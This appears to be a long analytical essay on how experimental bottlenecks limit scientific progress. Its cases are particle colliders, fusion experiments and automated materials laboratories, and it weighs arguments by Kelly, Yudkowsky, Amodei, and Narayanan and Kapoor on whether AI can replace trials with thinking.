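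The last two machines in the table are stages of the Future Circular Collider (FCC), which would need a new 91-kilometer tunnel. The first stage, FCC-ee, would collide electrons with their antiparticles, positrons, at up to 365 GeV. Its energy would be far below the LHC's, but its collisions would be cleaner, and it would measure the Higgs boson much more precisely. In May 2026 CERN's council adopted it as the preferred next project and set 2028 as the target for a decision (CERN, 2026). Physics Today's *If CERN can come up with the requisite billions* (2026) puts the cost at 15.3 billion Swiss francs, with construction starting in the early 2030s and data from about 2045. According to Swissinfo's *Le pari à 15 milliards du CERN dans un monde incertain*, the budget is still 4 billion francs short, even counting 3 billion euros that CERN hopes to get from the European Union.

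According to the 2013 workshop report, construction of an 80-kilometer ring might start in 2021. In the 13 years since that report, the planned start has slipped by about ten years.

China has a similar design, the CEPC, but the Chinese Academy of Sciences left it out of the five-year plan for 2026–2030. IHEP, the Beijing institute in charge of the CEPC, had aimed to deliver it before 2040 but now says this is no longer achievable (IHEP, 2026). CERN Courier's *CEPC matures, but approval is on hold* (2025) reports that the institute will apply again in 2030 unless CERN approves the FCC first, in which case it will try to join the FCC. Japan has made little progress towards building its proposed linear collider. If CERN can't raise the full sum, its first fallback is a reduced FCC-ee that costs about 15% less.

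*Comparative evaluation of future collider options* (Arduini, Benedikt and colleagues, 2025) concludes that no new collider at CERN can realistically start before the mid-2040s, however ready its technology is, because an upgraded LHC will need much of the laboratory's staff and money until the end of 2041. Better designs would do little to bring the date forward, since much of the wait is for the LHC to finish.

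The magnets are a technical obstacle for the second stage, FCC-hh. It would collide protons at 85 TeV using 14-tesla magnets made from niobium-tin, a brittle superconductor. Arduini and colleagues allow five years to get short test magnets to the required strength, ten years to make them five meters long and 15 to reach the full 15 meters. Manufacturing the magnets for the ring would take another 15 years. If CERN skipped FCC-ee and had all the money it needed, FCC-hh could start in 2055. On the current plan, it would start in 2074 with 12 times the energy the LHC had in 2010, a gain that used to take 11 years on the old trend.

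### Waiting for enough collisions

After a collider starts, physicists still have to wait for data. Interesting collisions are rare, and the number that a machine produces is

N = σ × L

where σ, the cross-section, measures how likely the reaction is, and L, the integrated luminosity, measures how many chances the beams have had to produce it. Shiltsev and Zimmermann calculate that the LHC can make about five million Higgs bosons in a year at a typical collision rate. The experiments can identify only a small fraction of them.

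Random counts vary by about the square root of their size. If physicists expect 10,000 events, the actual count will typically be off by about 100, or 1%. With 40,000 events it will be off by about 200, or 0.5%. Halving the statistical error therefore takes four times as much data. If a collider produces data at a constant rate and the statistical error is 1% after one year, the error will be 0.5% after four years and 0.25% after 16.

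Raising the collision rate is the obvious remedy. Over 50 years accelerator builders raised it more than a millionfold, which makes the statistical error a thousand times smaller for the same running time. It can be worth stopping a collider for years to do this. The LHC shut down in mid-2026 for an upgrade that will last until 2030. Arduini and colleagues list a yearly yield of data for the upgraded machine that is five times the LHC's original design figure. Because the LHC ran at up to twice its design rate, this is about two and a half times what it achieved in practice. At that rate, the upgraded machine needs less than three years to catch up with an LHC that had never stopped.

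According to CERN Courier's *CERN Council updates the European Strategy* (2026), FCC-ee would produce an expected six trillion Z bosons, heavy particles that carry the weak nuclear force, over its 15-year program. LEP's experiments recorded about 17 million. The statistical error would be about 600 times smaller. To get the full benefit, physicists would also have to reduce errors that don't shrink with more data, such as those from an imperfectly calibrated detector.

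Higher collision rates also make the data harder to handle. The LHC produces about a billion collisions per second, according to Jenni, and for many years the experiments could store only a few hundred of each second's collisions. A system called a trigger decides almost immediately whether to keep each event, and nobody can recover a valuable event that it rejects. At the LHC's design rate, up to 27 collisions occur each time two bunches of protons cross. The upgrade will raise this to about 130, so physicists will have more tracks to untangle.

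Better software for selecting events can save an experiment years of running. Suppose an experiment has 1,000 wanted events among 9,000 others that look similar. The total of 10,000 varies by chance by about 100, which is an error of 10% on the 1,000. If better software keeps 900 of the wanted events and only 900 of the others, the total varies by about 42, and the error falls to 4.7%. With the old software, the experiment would need about 4.5 times as much data to reach the same error. The new software also works on collisions recorded years ago.

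Physicists have used machine learning for this since before they found the Higgs boson. In October 2026 CERN and the French company Mistral agreed to build a large model trained on billions of simulated collisions. *CERN and Mistral partner to build AI foundation models for physics* (2026) reports that the model is meant to replace some of the specialized programs that reconstruct and identify particles. But even if such software kept all 1,000 good events in the example and nothing else, the error would still be 3.2%, and only more collisions could reduce it further.

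### Rescher's arms race against nature

In *Technological Escalation and the Exploration Model of Natural Science*, the philosopher Rescher (1996) argues that scientists should expect waits and costs like these. He pictures science as exploration, but of ranges of temperature, pressure, energy and other quantities instead of land. People start near the conditions they evolved in, where their senses work well. After making the main discoveries there, they need instruments to go farther. Each level of technology, usually about ten times better than the last in some respect, brings new discoveries until its users have found most of what it can reveal. They must then move to the next level, which is more complex and more expensive. Rescher calls this an "arms race against nature". He thinks it never ends, because there are new phenomena to find however far scientists explore, but that it keeps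 getting more expensive.

Proton colliders do run out of discoveries in roughly this way. By a rough formula in Shiltsev and Zimmermann, the heaviest particle that such a collider can discover has a mass proportional to

E^(2/3) × L^(1/6)

where E is now the collision energy. Because of the exponent of one-sixth, doubling the mass takes 2⁶, or 64, times as much data. A collider that runs at a constant rate would therefore need 64 years to double the reach it had after one. With a new machine of three times the energy, physicists could get there with the same amount of data. The record fits this. CERN's proton–antiproton collider found the W and Z bosons, the Tevatron found the top quark and the LHC found the Higgs boson, each while it was the most energetic collider in the world. The LHC has found no other new elementary particle in the 14 years since.

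*Collider Experiment* notes that the cost per GeV fell drastically as energies rose. But *Prospects for Colliders and Collider Physics to the 1 PeV Energy Scale* points out that the masses of the known particles are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale. Physicists may thus need ten times the energy for each new batch of discoveries, and decades of exponential growth in energy produced only steady progress. If a tenfold increase in energy halves the cost per GeV, the next machine costs five times as much as the last. The price stays level only if the cost per GeV also falls tenfold. Chip makers have similarly needed more researchers for each doubling of chip density.

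A new principle can interrupt the escalation. Before 1981, CERN's 400 GeV protons hit stationary targets, which made about 27 GeV available for new particles. CERN then stored antiprotons in the same ring and collided them with protons, which raised the available energy twentyfold, to 546 GeV, without a new tunnel. This step cost much less than the accelerator itself, though Rescher is probably right about the long run.

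His assumption that new phenomena are spread evenly is weaker. There may be nothing new to find until energies far above the Higgs boson's mass, in which case the next discovery will cost even more than his argument suggests. Physicists also return to old energies with better machines. From 1999, colliders in California and Japan worked at energies that others had reached 20 years earlier, but produced far more collisions, which let physicists measure a small difference between the behavior of matter and antimatter. Rescher counts precision and sensitivity among the ranges to be explored, so his theory can accommodate this. But it can also accommodate almost any discovery made with a better instrument, which makes it hard to refute.

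### Shorter accelerators

Plasma acceleration is the best-known candidate for the next new principle. A laser pulse or a bunch of particles shoots through a plasma, a gas whose electrons have separated from their atoms, and pushes the electrons aside. As they rush back, they set up a wave with a very strong electric field, which can accelerate a second bunch of particles. The metal structures in CERN's most advanced linear design would give particles up to 100 MeV of energy per meter. Plasmas have given them more than 10 GeV per meter over short distances. At these rates, a particle would need ten kilometers of metal structures to gain 1 TeV, but less than 100 meters of plasma.

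A collider would need many plasma stages in a row, with gaps between them, and the beam would have to stay extremely narrow throughout. The collider would also need a high collision rate, because a machine with the right energy but a hundredth of the rate would take 100 times as long to gather the same data. Arduini and colleagues report progress on beam quality but don't consider plasma a realistic alternative for the 2040s.

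They reach a similar conclusion about colliding muons, which are heavier relatives of the electron. Muons lose much less energy than electrons when they travel in a circle, and they don't split their energy among smaller parts as protons do. But they decay within millionths of a second unless they are moving close to the speed of light, and physicists have yet to show that they can squeeze a cloud of muons into a narrow beam before the muons decay.

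Developers should also be able to improve individual plasma stages quickly, because a single stage fits in a laboratory and a team can change the gas or the laser and try again the same day. The developers of FCC-hh's magnets, by comparison, need years for each longer prototype. Plasma developers will still need a much larger machine to find out whether dozens of stages work together.

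## Fusion experiments and whether thinking can replace trials

In late 2008 Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued against a sudden intelligence explosion in *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog The Technium. "Thinkism" was his name for the belief that people or machines can solve a problem just by thinking about it hard enough. He wrote that even physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would know nothing new without a particle collider.

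Kelly was responding to a scenario in which a superhuman AI takes a few hours to work out how proteins fold, orders custom proteins from online laboratories, and two days later has a tiny machine that can build better ones. He objected that nobody has the data for this, and that collecting it requires experiments on living things, which take days, months or years. A fast simulation doesn't remove the wait, because people still have to check it against the real process, which is no faster than before. He also wrote that no AI could think about all past "nuclear fission experiments" (he presumably meant fusion) and come up with working fusion in a day. He still expected AI to speed up science, perhaps a lot.

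One step in the scenario has since happened. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of most proteins, using about 170,000 structures that biologists had collected over almost fifty years of measurements. Fusion is a harder test, because some of the data it needs does not exist yet.

### Sixty shots a day

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei, usually of two heavy forms of hydrogen, and releases energy. The nuclei repel each other, so the fuel has to be heated, typically to above 100 million degrees. At that temperature it is a plasma, and most experiments use magnetic fields to keep it away from the walls. Physicists call each trial a shot. The operators charge the power supplies, let a little gas into an empty chamber, turn it into plasma, heat it and record what happens. Then they wait for the machine to cool and recharge.

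C-2U, a machine that Tri Alpha Energy ran in California until 2016, could fire every eight minutes, and each plasma lasted up to about a hundredth of a second. An eight-hour day of 60 shots therefore gave physicists up to about 0.6 seconds of plasma to study. Almost all the waiting was for the equipment, and engineers can shorten that kind of wait more easily than they can speed up cell growth.

Faster firing would not have been enough, though. Suppose a machine has 20 settings, each of which can be high or low. That gives 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. Trying them all would take about 48 years at 60 shots a day, and about 24 years at twice that rate.

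Knowing how the settings work saves far more time. If each setting raises or lowers performance by a fixed amount regardless of the others, the operators need one shot with everything low and one more for each setting, for a total of 21 shots in less than three hours. If pairs of settings also affect each other, each of the 190 pairs needs a shot too, and the total of 211 takes three and a half days. In real plasmas, settings interact in larger groups and two identical shots can give different results, so more shots are needed. But a physicist who can correctly rule out most interactions by reasoning can still save decades of shots.

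In 2017 Ted Baltz of Google and colleagues at both companies described searching C-2U's settings with an "optometrist algorithm", named for the way an optometrist shows a patient two lenses and asks which is better. Software randomly changed the best settings so far, the machine fired with the new settings, and an operator compared the two results. The settings the operator preferred became the starting point for the next change. The team left the choice to a person because no single number captured both the quality of a plasma and the limits of the equipment.

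The search led to an unexpected kind of plasma that lost energy less than half as fast as before. For a time the beams that heated it supplied more energy than it lost, although the machine was far from producing more energy than it used. It is hard to say how much of the gain came from the algorithm. To find out, a second team would have had to run the search by hand on the same machine for the same number of shots.

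### Learning without firing

In 2022 Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne used a simulator to train a neural network to control plasma in the center's tokamak, TCV. The machine holds plasma in a doughnut-shaped chamber for a few seconds at most, then needs about 15 minutes before the next shot. In the simulator, the network adjusted the voltages on 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second and received a score for how well it kept the plasma in the intended shape and place. It then controlled real plasmas with no further training, holding them in several difficult shapes and once keeping two separate plasmas in the chamber at the same time.

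This worked partly because the simulator only had to model a fairly narrow set of things. Physicists have had good equations for the balance between a plasma and its magnetic field since the 1950s, and the simulator did not have to predict how heat leaks out. During training, the team varied the quantities it was unsure of so that the network could handle a range of possible plasmas. It also trained the network to avoid conditions in which the simulator was unreliable.

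The network could also correct its mistakes before they grew. Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, quotes an ambition attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, to predict stable processes and control unstable ones. A controller that checks a plasma every ten-thousandth of a second can manage it even if nobody could predict its behavior a second ahead.

More recent work has combined simulation with records of real shots. In 2025 Allen Wang of MIT and colleagues published a study of how to shut down TCV's plasma safely, a process that is hard to simulate. Their model, part physics equations and part neural network, learned from 311 past shots, only five of them at high performance. The shutdowns it helped to design worked better than earlier ones. The model also made useful predictions for a plasma with 20% more current than usual. It learned this from very little high-performance data,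 but a new machine may require predictions for conditions that differ from past shots by much more than 20%.

In October 2025 Google DeepMind announced that it was working with Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which is building a tokamak called SPARC in Massachusetts. The company can use DeepMind's fast simulator, TORAX, to run millions of virtual shots before the machine starts. In January 2026 the company said it had installed the first of SPARC's 18 main magnets and planned to start the machine in 2027. Running virtual shots first is design ahead, in Drexler's sense, and it depends on SPARC behaving roughly as the simulator predicts.

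### Simulations that were wrong

Such predictions failed at the National Ignition Facility in California, which fires 192 laser beams to crush a small capsule of fuel until the fuel ignites. Its physicists had some of the world's most detailed simulation programs and data from decades of nuclear weapons tests. The programs predicted ignition, but a campaign to achieve it ended in 2012 without success. Uneven compression and small flaws in the capsules did more harm than the programs had predicted.

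The physicists needed ten more years of shots and redesigns before a capsule released 3.15 megajoules of energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light in December 2022. By then their predictions had become much better. Brian Spears and colleagues at the laboratory reported in 2025 that, before this shot, their machine-learning model had predicted a chance of ignition above 70%. They had trained it on simulations and then corrected it with the results of earlier shots. The facility's simulations became trustworthy only after experiments had come close to the conditions needed for ignition.

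Tokamaks have not come that close. In a power plant, the helium nuclei that fusion produces must supply most of the plasma's heat, and no tokamak has yet run this way. Turbulence in the plasma ranges from swirls smaller than a millimeter to movements across much of the machine, so simulating all of it in detail takes too much computing. Fast simulators use simplified turbulence models, which may fail in conditions nobody has tested.

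Fast neutrons from fusion also damage the reactor's walls. They knock atoms in the metal out of place and create helium inside it, which can make it swell or crack. Engineers can cause similar damage within days by firing ions at a sample, but ions reach only a thin layer and do not have all the same effects. To find out how a wall ages in a power plant, engineers need a strong source of fast neutrons and a test that lasts months or years.

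Better tools can shorten some of these waits. ITER, the international tokamak in France, has been under construction since 2010, and its managers plan to begin research in 2034. Researchers should be able to answer several of the same questions with SPARC, whose plasma has about a fortieth the volume. SPARC can be smaller because a new superconducting tape lets its magnets produce a field 2.3 times as strong. Other things being equal, fusion power per cubic meter rises with the fourth power of the field, so a field that much stronger produces about 28 times as much power per cubic meter. Even so, SPARC will have taken about six years to build if it starts operating in 2027.

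Kelly is therefore right that working fusion can't be achieved in a day, since even a perfect design would take years to build. But for his critics to be right, a machine only has to think well enough to achieve it with far fewer experiments than people would use.

### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky had argued for something like this a few months earlier, in the short story *That Alien Message* (2008). It is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is as able as Einstein. One day stars across the galaxy begin to brighten and dim, one per second, in a pattern timed to reach Earth. The pattern stops after a month and a half, having delivered about four million bits. Scientists find that the bits form a grid that looks like a picture of objects in a space with more dimensions than ours.

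Ten years later a second picture arrives, and physicists use it to work out how the objects move. From the third they work out how the motion changes, and the next few look almost exactly as they expect. The senders turn out to be slow, not very bright creatures running Earth as a simulation on their computer. People learn about the senders' psychology, get access to their internet and send orders to their laboratories. All this takes half a billion years on Earth but only three days for the senders.

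Yudkowsky argued that even Einstein came nowhere near using his observations efficiently. He wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. He accepted that data limits what can be inferred, since one bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, but he thought this limit was far above anything people achieve.

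The same limit applies to the machine with 20 settings. If each shot gives a yes-or-no answer that rules out half the remaining combinations, 20 shots are enough to find the best of a million, and C-2U could have fired them in two hours and 40 minutes. But such shots are hard to find unless the operators already know a good deal about how the settings work, because otherwise testing one combination reveals little about the rest.

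A computational physicist made a similar objection in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). The gravitational attraction between two apples half a meter apart would move each of them only about a billionth of a meter in ten seconds. (The essay's own figure is ten times smaller because it leaves out the apple's mass when calculating the acceleration.) Even a faint breeze would hide that movement. To measure this kind of attraction in the 1790s, Henry Cavendish had to set up a deliberate experiment with a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and a case to keep out drafts. More frames of the falling apple add little, since they mostly repeat the earlier ones. The essay also asks readers to study two pictures, then reveals that both are computer graphics made without Newton's or Einstein's theory of gravity.

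In the comments, one reader replied that general relativity has a short equation, and that a mind that prefers simple theories might think of it early even if it is hard to calculate with. Yudkowsky claimed little more than this, so both sides may be right. A webcam might be enough to suggest general relativity, but not to show that it is true. Fusion physicists already have plenty of hypotheses about turbulence, but they need to know which are correct and how large the effects are in a machine that nobody has run.

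### Software and space probes

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares returned to the subject in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They accept that fast thinkers must sometimes wait, which limits them in the way Amdahl's law describes, but argue that a good thinker can also change what it has to wait for.

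The supplement suggests several ways to do this, and fusion researchers have used most of them. They search old data for answers, as Wang's group did, or find a quicker test that is nearly as good, such as damaging metal with ions. A thinker can also run many rough tests at once, or combine several in one experiment and separate their results afterwards. Sometimes it can skip the test and build something that works whichever of its guesses is right. The Lausanne controller was a modest example of this, because its training covered a range of possible plasmas.

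The supplement's main practical evidence that people already think more when each trial costs more is a comparison between software and space probes. Changing software is cheap, so programmers release a version that doesn't quite work and fix whatever breaks. A space probe is expensive and usually out of reach after launch, so its engineers think for much longer, include as many experiments as they can, and add instruments they can repurpose from Earth.

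Space probes also show how much testing this still requires. The James Webb Space Telescope unfolded correctly in space at the first attempt, in 2022, but its engineers had spent years shaking, freezing and unfolding its parts on the ground. In 2018 some fasteners came loose during a test of its sunshield, a fault their planning had missed. Probe designers also work with physics they know very well. ITER, a single machine that took decades to design, is the nearest fusion equivalent of a probe. Tri Alpha worked more like a software company, building a series of fairly small machines and changing each one based on what it learned from the last.

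Another of the supplement's examples is the eight-year wait for a test of general relativity. Astronomers photographed stars near the eclipsed Sun in 1919 and found that its gravity had bent their light as Einstein predicted. By then the theory had explained a drift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century, which Newton's theory could not. The supplement argues that careful thinkers could have accepted the theory on that evidence, and that scientists insist on new observations mainly because people tend to fit their theories to the observations they already have. This is a good argument that the eight-year wait was avoidable, but the measurements of Mercury had themselves taken astronomers well over a century.

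*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, points to inventions that came late even though people already had everything they needed to make them. The Romans could have made a hot-air balloon, but the first one on record to carry people flew in 1783. The essay also describes a robotic system that runs 1,536 chemical tests at a time, and proposes shrinking experiments so that a small building could hold millions. This could work well in chemistry but works badly for fusion, because a small plasma has more surface for its volume and loses heat faster. SPARC can be smaller than ITER only because its magnets are stronger, and it still needs a large building of its own.

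### Waiting at first, then finding ways round

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei takes a position between Kelly's and Yudkowsky's. He imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He rejects both the idea that it would transform the world in days and the idea that it would add very little. He proposes asking about the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much each addition of it helps. More pilots don't help an air force that has run out of planes, and a laboratory may also have more intelligence than it can use.

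Amodei lists several things that might limit progress. Cells, animals and hardware work at their own speed, and many experiments have to be done in sequence. Data may be missing. Some systems are chaotic, so nobody can predict them far ahead. Human laws and habits change slowly, and physical laws don't change at all. His example of missing data, which is close to Kelly's, is particle physics, where there are many theories and too little collision data to choose between them. He doubts superintelligence would help much there, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

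Unlike Kelly, he thinks AI could eventually use its intelligence to develop tools that shorten the wait, such as a test on cells that replaces one on live animals. AI would be heavily limited at first but would increasingly find ways around the limits. His forecast of a century of biological progress in five to ten years depends on this.

Amodei takes his evidence from biology, where he estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of the progress. He thinks many more talented researchers could raise that rate at least tenfold. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck, and most of the discoveries do not depend on one another. Some also came later than necessary. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but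 took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes.

The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks, because part of the 25 years was a wait for data. In the 1980s biologists had found only some odd repeated sequences of DNA. They recognized an immune system around 2005 by comparing the sequences with those of viruses, which required databases that had not existed earlier. But not all of the seven or so years after that were necessary, and a better thinker might have saved several of them.

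Some readers think Amodei concedes too much. In a LessWrong discussion of the essay, one commenter asks how he can be confident that there is no way to speed up or avoid most of these bottlenecks. Amodei is not quite so confident, since he treats many of them as temporary, but he expects them to affect the pace of science more than further gains in intelligence.

### Limits outside the machine

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the limits to last much longer. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that AI will transform the economy over decades. They compare self-driving cars with DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned within hours to play chess better than any person by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved in a similar loop, in which better software let them drive in harder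 conditions and so collect better data, but this took more than two decades. Developers could expand each round of testing only a little because a crash, unlike a lost game of chess, can kill someone.

Tokamaks have a milder version of this problem. When a plasma goes out of control in a small machine, the operators usually just fire again. In a machine of ITER's size, the escaping energy could melt part of the wall, so the operators will have to raise the power in cautious steps and can't learn as freely from failures.

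Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that much useful knowledge exists only in the habits of particular organizations, where an AI would have to learn it on the job. Companies may not want to share what their systems learn. To make discoveries in medicine or economic policy, AI would need to experiment on people, and societies probably won't let such experiments multiply quickly. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that an AI can't remove such limits by improving its own design, so they don't expect recursive self-improvement to lead to superintelligence.

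One of their testable predictions was that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting political events, because most of the remaining error comes from the unpredictability of the events. The forecasting site Metaculus compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August 2026 that were not limited to politics. The professionals were ahead by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap had been 20 points in spring 2025. If the AI systems stop improving near this level, the prediction will look right, but they have caught up so fast that it is too early to tell.

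In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation with the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra, Narayanan named two things that would count against his view: a convincing simulation of real tasks, and an AI that carried over what it had learned in games to open-ended work. The Lausanne controller meets the first condition for one task with known equations. A hospital or a law firm is much harder to simulate.

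Cotra objected that Narayanan was asking when the slowest users would adopt AI, while she wanted to know where the first dangerous effects would appear. Regulation slows hospitals, but it may do little to slow criminals or a company that uses AI mainly to build better AI. The limits Narayanan describes are strongest where people obey rules and errors have serious consequences.

### Four machines or two

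Suppose a fusion program needs four machines, one after another, and each takes a year to design, three to build and one to run. The program lasts 20 years, or 16 if AI makes the design work instantaneous.

Kelly's argument holds only if the number of machines and the time it takes to build them both stay roughly as they are. He is probably right that the records of past experiments lack some of the necessary data, at least on walls and on plasmas that heat themselves. He has less support for thinking that the experiments needed to get those data must be as numerous and as slow as human researchers would make them.

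Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on the AI being able to skip machines. If it learns enough from the first machine to go straight to the last, the program takes eight years, or four if it also halves the time for building and running. This would require thinking to remain a good substitute for trials even where the theory is incomplete, which is where the ignition facility's simulations failed. Amodei's argument can hold even if early machines take a long time to build and run, but only if developing the tools that shorten later trials depends mainly on insight. If each tool takes its own long series of trials, the AI will be slow to find ways around the limits.

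Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on outside constraints remaining in force. If each of the two remaining machines has to wait two years for a permit, the four-year program takes eight years, and better engineering would not shorten the wait. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, suggests drawing a pie chart of whatever is holding up a project, with insight as one slice and routine work as another. In a fusion program, the slices for permits and construction would grow as design work became faster.

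SPARC will provide some evidence on whether thinking can replace trials. Its designers have published predictions of how its plasma will behave, and the machine should operate well beyond the conditions in which they fitted their models. If its first high-power shots match the predictions, the modelling will have replaced many trials. If the shots fall short, as the first attempts at ignition did, the designers will have to learn from the machine one shot at a time.

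## Automated materials laboratories and the number of things left to test

Fusion researchers wait years for each new machine. In materials science, a single trial is often small and cheap, but there are far more possible trials than anyone can run. *Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) models economic growth around this kind of surplus. In the model, new ideas come from combining old ones, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties. With 100 ideas there are 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 possible pairs, and with 200 there are 19,900. A laboratory that tests 1,000 pairs a year can cover about 20% of the pairs from 100 ideas in a year. If its capacity and the number of ideas both double, it can cover only about 10%. Weitzman, an economist, concluded that growth is ultimately limited by people's capacity to develop possible ideas into usable ones, because the number of possible ideas grows faster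 than that capacity.

### When pairs outnumber tests

*Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on models of this kind, calculates how the stock of ideas grows if 1% of pairs turn out to be useful and each success becomes an ingredient for the next round. The stock rises from 100 to 149, 209, 316, 596, 1,871 and, after six rounds, 17,591. If each test costs $1 million, the sixth round costs about $1.6 trillion, which is less than a tenth of what the US economy produced in 2020. The seventh round has 153 million new pairs and would cost seven times everything the country produced that year, so from then on the budget limits how quickly new pairs can be tested.

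Weitzman's equation for new ideas, as Privileggi (2010), in *On the Transition Dynamics in Endogenous Recombinant Growth Models*, restates it, is

ΔA = H × π(J/H)

where H is the number of untested pairs, J is total spending on research, and π is the chance that a pair succeeds, which rises with the money spent on it. When H is huge, each pair gets very little money, and π is roughly proportional to that amount. Doubling H then halves the spending per pair and so halves each pair's chance of success, which leaves the number of successes unchanged. In the essay's example, a useful idea costs $100 million on average, because 100 tests yield one success. A country that spends $1 trillion a year gets 10,000 useful ideas, whether it has a billion pairs to choose from or a trillion.

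The model therefore gives steady exponential growth in the long run if the cost of a useful idea settles at a fixed level, the economy keeps spending a fixed share of its output on research, and output grows in step with knowledge. If spending stayed flat, the same number of new ideas would arrive each year however many had accumulated, so accumulated ideas speed up discovery only by increasing research spending. According to the essay, growth can stop if ideas become steadily harder to combine, and can become infinite if they become steadily easier to combine.

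Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, let the economy choose how much to spend on research. They find that it grows in the long run at the rate

g = (r − ρ)/σ

where r is the long-run return on capital, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, and σ measures how much they dislike uneven consumption. If r is 5%, ρ is 2% and σ is 2, growth is 1.5% a year. If r is below ρ, research eventually stops being worth its cost and the economy stagnates. It can also stagnate with a high r if it starts with too little capital for its stock of knowledge.

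*Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) gives the combinations a larger role. In Jones's model, combinations differ in quality and quickly become rarer as quality rises. If quality follows a normal distribution, half of all combinations beat a technology of average quality, but only about one in 3.5 million beats a technology five standard deviations above average. The number of combinations grows fast enough to offset this, and the result is again steady exponential growth. But the model assumes that researchers can look through all the combinations without using any resources, and need resources only to develop the promising ones. If examining each combination also took resources, progress would slow down.

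Materials scientists want ways to assess materials without running a lengthy experiment on each one, because there are so many candidates. About 80 usable chemical elements give 3,160 possible pairs, 82,160 sets of three and almost 1.6 million sets of four. Each set can form compounds with different proportions and arrangements of atoms, and the same compound can behave differently after different heating and cooling.

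### GNoME and A-Lab

In November 2023, Google DeepMind published the predictions of GNoME, a neural network that estimates the energy of a proposed crystal. A crystal counts as stable if its atoms could not lower their energy by rearranging into other known compounds. The researchers used slower quantum-physics calculations to check whether GNoME's best candidates were stable, then trained the network on the results and repeated the process. By the last round, more than 80% of the candidates derived from known structures passed the check. The researchers could improve their tool quickly because every trial was a computation.

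GNoME's list had 2.2 million crystals, about 380,000 of which looked stable even when compared with the rest of the list. Researchers had previously known of about 48,000 stable crystals. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the new ones.

*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri found little evidence that GNoME's candidates were at once new, credible and useful. Calculating a crystal's energy doesn't show whether it conducts electricity well or makes a good battery, and some of the candidates contained radioactive elements too scarce for practical use. GNoME therefore removed nearly all the work of calculating energies but did not reduce the work of testing for other properties.

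*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, where researchers used robots to try to make predicted compounds. The researchers chose targets that were stable or very nearly so according to both the Materials Project, a public database, and Google DeepMind's data, and that should survive in open air. For each target, a model trained on published syntheses proposed up to five recipes, and another model proposed a temperature. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them for four hours in one of four furnaces, ground up the product and examined it with X-rays. Software compared the X-ray pattern with the one expected from the target. If the target made up less than half of the product, a planning program chose a new recipe.

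In 17 days, A-Lab tried 353 recipes, an average of one every 70 minutes, and made 36 of its 57 targets by the corrected count. Only about 30% of the recipes worked. Thirty of the 36 successes came from recipes modeled on published ones, so most of A-Lab's success depended on trials that other chemists had already run. The other six came from the planning program.

At that pace, trying to make all 380,000 of GNoME's most stable crystals would take about 310 years. Nobody would want to make all of them, but the estimate is a small example of Weitzman's point.

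Other chemists, including Leslie Schoop of Princeton and Robert Palgrave of University College London, went through A-Lab's products one by one and concluded in 2024 that it had not discovered any new materials. They thought that its software had misread many of the X-ray patterns and that the predictions ignored disorder. A computed crystal gives each kind of atom its own fixed positions, but in a real crystal two metals often share the same positions at random. They thought about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably disordered compounds that were already known.

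A-Lab's researchers responded to the criticism in an *Author Correction* to their paper. After re-examining the X-ray patterns by hand, they stood by 36 of 40 reported successes but found that X-rays alone were inconclusive for the other four. The original count of 41 out of 58 had included another compound, which they removed because it had been in the software's training data by mistake. They largely conceded the point about novelty, saying they had meant that the materials were "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". The word "novel" was removed from the paper's original title, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*.

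The correction is good evidence that A-Lab can plan and carry out syntheses without help. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about disorder, because a partly disordered version of a target counts as a success in the paper. A count of robot-hours also leaves out the time chemists spend settling disputes about the results. A-Lab ran for 17 days, and chemists were still working out what it had made more than two years after the paper came out.

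### Laboratories in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now call a laboratory "self-driving" if software chooses the experiments and machines carry them out. Many of the fastest work with liquids. Rainbow, which has four robotic modules, carried out 3,648 syntheses of perovskite nanocrystals, tiny crystals that emit light. According to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, it searched for the best recipes for six colors and then scaled up its synthesis 30-fold. PoLARIS, a system from North Carolina State University and Brown University, makes lead-free nanocrystals inside small moving droplets. Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية… الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صميم الاكتشاف* reports that it ran 120 experiments in 12 hours, or one every six minutes, and used the results of each round to set the recipe for the next.

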